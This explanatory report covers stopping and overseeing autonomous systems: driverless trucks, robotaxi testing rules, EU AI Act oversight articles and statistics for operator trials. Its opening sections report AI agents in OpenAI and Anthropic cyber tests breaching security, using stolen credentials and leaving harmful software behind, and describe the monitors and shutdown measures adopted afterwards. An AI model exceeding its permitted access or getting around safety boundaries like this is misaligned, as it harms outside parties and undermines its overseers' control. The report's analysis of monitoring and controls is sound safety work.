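A safety operator can watch one truck, but nobody can keep up with hundreds of agents by reading their messages. At ten seconds a message, reading the 70,000 messages from those five days would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. METR's investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

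Stopping many agents also takes longer than stopping a truck. OpenAI began ending the active runs on 19 July and blocked the test the next day. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version. A team should therefore list every running copy before a test and have a single command that stops them all. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

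Stopping a truck in a safe place ends most of the danger, but after a software agent stops, a stolen password still works, an email stays sent and harmful software stays on the computers that downloaded it. The operator therefore also needs to cut the network connection and cancel the agent's credentials. It makes sense to do these first, because they also restrict copies that nobody has found yet. The team can then save the logs, warn anyone affected and restore damaged data from backups.

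Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause damage. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases may have deleted some from the first but not yet written them to the second. Engineers can prevent this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect either together or not at all. The agent can then stop after any complete transaction.

### What the companies changed

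Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. It is also setting clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In thirty minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions, and 700 such agents take 252,000. For most tests, it would be better to pause at once and investigate afterwards, because a needless pause wastes little more than computing time. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when the staff it pages don't respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

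OpenAI had already changed how it monitors long tasks after a separate problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes unwanted actions by a model staff were using internally. The company paused access, then restored it to a limited extent with monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The monitor has to check whether each action is allowed and also answer OpenAI's question, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" An agent might have permission to read a customer list, compress a file and open an outside connection, but doing all three in a row could mean that the list is leaving the company. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the system can pause the session if the model seems to be getting around an instruction or a safety boundary.

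This resembles runtime assurance, but the truck's monitor can calculate a stopping distance, and no such formula predicts the result of a series of commands. The agent's monitor will sometimes be wrong, so the user still needs to see what the agent is doing and be able to stop it. OpenAI says it gave users more visibility and control as part of the same change.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, including those with outside partners. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training and organizational changes. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its contractors' environments more rigorously, and was arranging for METR to review the incidents.

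U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to Entrepreneur. A kill switch could end an attack in progress, but somebody would have to decide to use it, and the stolen credentials would still work afterwards.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for designing a system that people can oversee and for testing one in the real world. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system need to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and remain aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button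 or a similar procedure. For the agent that is moving customer records, a safe state would have to be the end of a complete transaction.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, outside the supervised test schemes that regulators run. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority for approval. In many cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once, by up to six more. The people it affects must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

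The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had come into force that month, postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The postponement does not appear to cover Article 60, which belongs to a different chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A company could therefore have to provide qualified oversight for a real-world test more than a year before it has to design the finished product for human oversight.

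The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have fallen outside both articles. The Act generally exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and both companies had planned to test in closed environments.

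## Testing the controls and their operators

A team should test stop buttons, lost-link routines and operators before relying on them, just as it should test the network boundary around a software agent.

### Checks before each run

The driverless truck gives people at least six ways to stop it or take control: the brake pedal, the steering override, the disconnect switch, the emergency stop in the cab, the hand-held wireless stop and the remote operator's stop command. The team has to test them one at a time, because a working stop hides a broken one if somebody uses both together. A stop with two channels can also hide a fault, because the truck still halts when one channel has failed. The team therefore has to disconnect each channel in turn and check that the other works alone.

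The team should also measure the stopping distance. At 10 kilometres an hour, with a half-second delay and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the truck should stop in about 2.7 metres, but two hidden faults would lengthen that distance.

| Fault | Extra distance at 10 km/h | Extra distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The delay doubles to one second | 1.4 m | 5.6 m |
| The braking halves to 1.5 m/s² | 1.3 m | 20.6 m |

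At low speed the two faults look almost the same, but at 40 kilometres an hour the weak brakes are nearly four times as bad. The team should therefore compare the deceleration in the log with the expected value, or make one stop a day at full test speed.

To simulate a lost link, the team blocks the radio messages while the truck moves at walking pace, and checks that it waits the preset time and then carries out its lost-link routine. The team should block each direction separately. If only the picture fails, the truck still follows commands from an operator who can't see the road. The operator can also lose only the commands and be left watching live video of a truck that doesn't respond. The team should also restore the link halfway through the stop and check that the truck finishes stopping before it does anything else.

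Testing a radio stop can be dangerous. In 1999, a team testing its transmitter sent the signal that destroyed a Global Hawk. To avoid broadcasting the command, a team can send it through a cable or into a *dummy load*, a device that absorbs the signal. Before transmitting over the air, the team has to find out which other vehicles are within range.

Reading the parameters back shows which values the truck holds, but not whether the software uses them. To check that, the team can set a temporary limit of 5 kilometres an hour, command a speed of 10 and see whether the truck stays within the limit. The team then has to restore the approved values and read them back to confirm that the temporary limit is gone. A comparable check for a software agent is to start a harmless copy, cancel its password and confirm that its next tool call fails.

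These checks are in addition to earlier tests away from traffic. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 testing rules, requires a company to test its vehicles under controlled conditions before testing them on public roads. Those conditions must simulate, as closely as practicable, each kind of environment in which the vehicles will operate.

### Trials with unexpected faults

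A pre-run check shows that the brakes work when somebody presses the pedal, but the team needs trials with people to find out whether the operator will press it in time. MIL-STD-46855, the US military's standard for human engineering, requires operators to perform normal, emergency and degraded-mode tasks during the final system test. It also requires contractors to verify that the people who will staff the system can operate it where they will use it. The engineers who wrote the driving software are poor test subjects because they know its weaknesses.

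| Condition | Trial with the truck | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The truck brakes for a parked car a little later than usual, but safely | Get ready to brake, and leave the truck alone |
| Emergency | The software does not react to a dummy pedestrian | Brake at once |
| Degraded | The camera picture freezes during remote driving | Notice, and stop the truck |

The normal trials are easy to leave out. Without them, an operator who brakes at every obstacle would get a perfect result.

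Operators should agree beforehand that faults may occur during their shifts, without knowing when. Only the person who injects the fault and the test director need to know the timing. The trial should take place on a closed course, with soft obstacles and a separate automatic stop that halts the truck if the operator hasn't acted by a certain point. The team counts each of these automatic stops as a miss. It should also avoid letting operators see the automatic stop work, or they may start to rely on it.

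If a fault occurs every ten minutes, the trial measures how operators handle faults they expect. A single unexpected fault after four hours of uneventful driving is closer to the real job, but testing 30 of these faults takes 120 hours of driving.

Real incidents are a good source of faults to use in tests. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could flag a harmless rounding error as a wrong position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A team could trigger a false position fault while its own truck is in a bend and see whether the operator or the automatic fallback keeps it on the road.

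### What to measure

The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for people working with autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature, so using several measures is better than relying on one.

| Measure | How the team obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interventions | Share of dangerous faults that the operator handled too late or not at all | Needs many trials |
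| Unnecessary interventions | Share of harmless events in which the operator took over | Ignores what the operator could know at the time |
| Takeover time | Time from an alert, or an agreed marker, to the first deliberate input | Leaves out people who never respond |
| Control quality | Peak braking, steering reversals, distance to obstacles | A justified emergency stop looks rough |
| Situation-awareness questions | Pause the simulator, blank the displays and ask what is happening | Also tests memory, and puts the operator on guard |
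| NASA Task Load Index | Operators rate six kinds of demand after the run | Relies on recollection |
| System Usability Scale | Operators rate ten statements about the interface | Measures opinion |

The first two measures belong together. Suppose each of two operators faces 40 dangerous events and 40 harmless ones. The first catches 38 of the dangers but also takes over in 20 harmless events. The second catches 36 and takes over needlessly in four. Psychologists measure how well a person tells two kinds of event apart with:

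d′ = z(share of dangers caught) − z(share of harmless events interrupted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first operator scores about 1.6 and the second about 2.6, so the second is better at telling danger from a false alarm. A team testing near pedestrians might still prefer the first, who misses half as many dangers.

For takeover time, the share of operators who acted before the last safe moment is more useful than the average, which leaves out operators who never acted. If 18 of 20 people brake after 1.5 seconds and the other two never brake, the average is a fast 1.5 seconds even though 10% of the operators hit the obstacle.

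During a paused run, the questions can follow the three levels of situation awareness: where the nearest vehicle is, why the truck has just slowed down, and what it will do at the next junction. The pauses should come at random times, because operators soon learn to memorize the display if the pauses are regular. A truck on the road can't be paused this way, so an instructor can ask the questions aloud instead, but answering them takes attention from the road.

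The *NASA Task Load Index* covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Operators rate each from 0 to 100, and in the original version they also choose the more important item from each of the 15 possible pairs. Each item's weight is the number of times they choose it, and the overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15. A low score can still indicate a problem, because an operator with very little to do may stop watching.

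The *System Usability Scale*, which the Department suggests to test teams, has ten statements that operators rate from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are positive about the system and the even-numbered ones are negative. Each odd-numbered statement contributes its rating minus 1, each even-numbered one contributes 5 minus its rating, and the total times 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. An operator who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2 gives the system a score of 75.

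That number is useful for comparing two versions of an interface, but it doesn't show that an operator will intervene in time. People rate how easy the controls felt to use, but the danger is that they won't use them. People can also misjudge their own performance, as many drivers did in the simulator study by Favaro and colleagues. A designer could probably raise the score by removing an annoying warning that tells operators to look at the road.

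### How many trials it takes

If an operator or a stop control succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is pⁿ. A team can claim a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence when a system that was only that good would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For 99%, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is just over 298, which means 299 trials. Allowing for one failure takes more.

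| Claimed success rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to choose its column before the trials begin. If it plans 299 trials, has a failure and then adds trials until the results support the claim, the stated confidence no longer holds. A system that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 299 trials without a failure.

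A machine that presses the stop button every 30 seconds can finish 299 hardware trials in two and a half hours. Those trials would cover only one button, one battery and one temperature, so the team should spread them over several units and days.

Repeated drills with people are much weaker evidence. Suppose ten operators each complete 30 drills successfully, but one in 20 operators overall freezes in every emergency and the rest never do. The chance that a group of ten includes nobody who freezes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the team could easily record 300 perfect drills even though operators in general succeed only 95% of the time. This problem mostly disappears if only those ten will ever do the job. Even then, the drills aren't independent, because after the first one everyone knows that the truck may fail to brake, and people take over faster the second time.

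To claim that 99% of operators would handle their first surprise, a team would need to test 299 different people. Few teams have that many, so they have to claim less and add other protection. If 29 operators each handle one surprise, the team can claim 90% for operators. If an automatic monitor passes 299 trials, the team can claim 99% for the monitor. If the two fail independently, both would miss at most one danger in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01). The confidence that both claims hold is only about 90%, and the calculation leaves out any danger that the monitor can't detect, such as the cones.

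### Replaying an intervention

After an operator steps in, engineers can use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They first replay the log with the operator's input and check that the simulated truck moves as the real one did. They then remove the input and let the same version of the driving software continue. Because small differences can change the outcome, they repeat this with slightly different values for road grip, sensor errors and the movements of other people. If 30 of 1,000 replays end in a collision, the intervention removed a risk of about 3%.

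The replay can be badly wrong after a silent failure. Some simulators feed the driving software a list of objects from its own log. The software never detected the cones, so the list would omit them, and the simulated truck would drive safely through an empty lane. Engineers have to place the cones in the simulation from the video or a site survey and let the software try to detect them. They also need artificial camera pictures for the part of the road the real truck never reached. Other road users are even harder to simulate, since nobody knows whether a pedestrian would have jumped back.

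A replay may show that the truck would have stopped anyway. The operator could not have known that and shouldn't be reprimanded for intervening, or they may wait too long next time.

In California, each test vehicle needs a separate recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must preserve the data for three years. That rule doesn't cover collisions that an operator prevented, so a team that wants to replay those incidents in simulation has to save the data itself. California also requires companies to report every takeover caused by a system failure, regardless of the outcome a simulation predicts.

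### Disengagement counts and what replaced them

California's disengagement reports came out once a year until the DMV dropped them in 2026. The former rule in the California Code of Regulations covered failures of the technology and any case in which the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Anyone could divide a company's miles by its number of disengagements and compare the result with its competitors'.

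*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives an early example. The car supplier Delphi reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles (5,030 kilometres), or one every 17.6 miles. The reasons included poor lane markings, lane changes in heavy traffic and failure to detect a traffic light. All disengagements counted equally, although a missed red light can kill somebody and a faded line may only be a nuisance.

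The count falls when the software improves, but also when the company moves to quieter roads, tells its operators to intervene less often, or has operators who pay less attention. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a vehicle is ready to drive alone. Consumer Watchdog had a point when it concluded from the early reports that the cars still needed drivers, because a high count is better evidence that a vehicle isn't ready. The counts can still show a trend within one company if the route and the rule for when to intervene stay the same.

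Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles (14.5 million kilometres) from December 2024 to November 2025, the last period covered by yearly figures, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly paper. The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to file monthly reports instead. Monthly reporting began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August if they took effect on the day of adoption.

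| Report | What a company must count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver after a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably | Bad decisions by software that the company considers to be working |
| Immobilizations | Driverless vehicles that stop in a traffic lane until somebody retrieves or drives them | Long stops that end without such help |
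| Hard braking | Braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph (56 km/h) | Slower streets, and dangers for which the vehicle never braked |
| Distance | All miles in autonomous mode | How difficult the roads were |

It is unclear whether a takeover at the cones would count as a system failure. The old definition clearly covered it, because safety required the driver to act. Under the new definition, a company could argue that the software had only misread the scene, not malfunctioned. The DMV's categories of causes include construction and the actions of other road users, which suggests it expects a broader reading. If companies interpret the definition differently, their figures will be as hard to compare as before.

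The State Assembly paper gives the San Francisco power cut as an example of immobilization. But the definition, read literally, covers few of Waymo's long stops that day, because nearly all of them ended without anyone retrieving the car.

### Before the onboard operator leaves

A team can use the earlier formula for the distance between crashes to estimate how much removing the operator would raise the crash rate. If the vehicle has no other protection, removing an operator who catches 85% of its dangerous failures makes it crash 6.7 times as often, and removing one who catches 99% makes it crash 100 times as often. The software and its automatic fallbacks have to improve by that factor to keep the crash rate the same.

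Takeovers during testing give the most direct evidence of whether the vehicle can run without an operator on board. For each takeover, the team should show by replay what the vehicle would have done alone, or show what the team has since changed. The automatic fallbacks need separate fault trials, including some in which other equipment has already failed. Before the first driverless run, the team should write down the conditions under which an operator would return to the vehicle.

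A crash in San Francisco shows why these trials should continue past the first stop. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). A person in the driver's seat would probably have realized that someone was under the car. Regulators that rely on a company's recordings also need to see them in full. The State Assembly paper says the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

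California now requires at least 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) of testing with a driver before a company may apply to test a car without one. Heavy trucks need at least 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which may be in other states. The company must also report the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking, monitor the communication link continuously over a redundant network, and explain how the vehicle stops safely if its normal fallback fails. To raise the approved top speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) or test in a new area, the company must apply again after at least 25,000 more miles with a driver for a car, or 250,000 for a heavy truck.

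Tests over these distances can reveal that a car is far from ready, but they are too short to show that it is safe. By the same statistics as before, 50,000 miles without a crash support only the claim that crashes happen less than once in about 16,700 miles. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them some 240 million miles without a death.

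Most of the case therefore has to come from other evidence. Companies must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For driverless tests, it must state the average and maximum communication delays between the vehicle and its remote assistants. The maximum is useful because a median can look good even when some messages arrive far too late. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV will judge the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts, but that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The lack of a definition gives the DMV room to weigh unusual designs, but leaves companies unsure how much evidence is enough.

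Some companies have voluntarily sought an outside opinion. Motional (2021) announced that TÜV SÜD, a technical inspection firm, had endorsed its operation with an empty driver's seat. An independent assessment is valuable if the assessor can see the failures. Motional also said that its staff had spent more than 100,000 hours on the safety evaluation, but that figure measures only effort.

### Nuro's driverless tests

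On 24 November 2026, Nuro, Uber and the carmaker Lucid announced that they had begun testing robotaxis without anyone in the driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the car and Uber designs the passenger experience. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026) reports that tests with a driver had begun in December 2025 and that California granted the driverless permit in May. The permit covers two counties, by day and night, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to Electrek. The first tests are in four cities, including Palo Alto and Mountain View.

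GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) notes that the companies waited about six months after getting permission and kept safety operators in their Houston cars. Both are signs of caution, though neither shows that the cars are safe. The two reports describe the fleet, the cities and the planned launch in early 2027, but give no rates of takeovers or failures. Mileage alone would be weak evidence of safety, because Lucid's 100 cars would together reach 50,000 miles after 500 miles each.

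The braking system deserves its own fault trial. Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's car divides the braking between the electric motor and the hydraulic brakes. Sensors report how much braking force is available. If that reading is too high, the software may brake too late, and nobody on board can press the pedal harder. Testers could falsify the reading on a closed course and check whether the car detects that it is slowing less than it should.

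Since July 2026, a company applying to test driverless cars in California must certify that remote staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer emergency services within 30 seconds. A letter about the draft rules, on the website of San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, proposes that the DMV check whether companies meet this standard by collecting monthly figures for calls answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The monthly reports required by the adopted testing rules don't include these figures. After the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the power cut, the proposal seems reasonable, and a company could compile most of the figures from its phone records.
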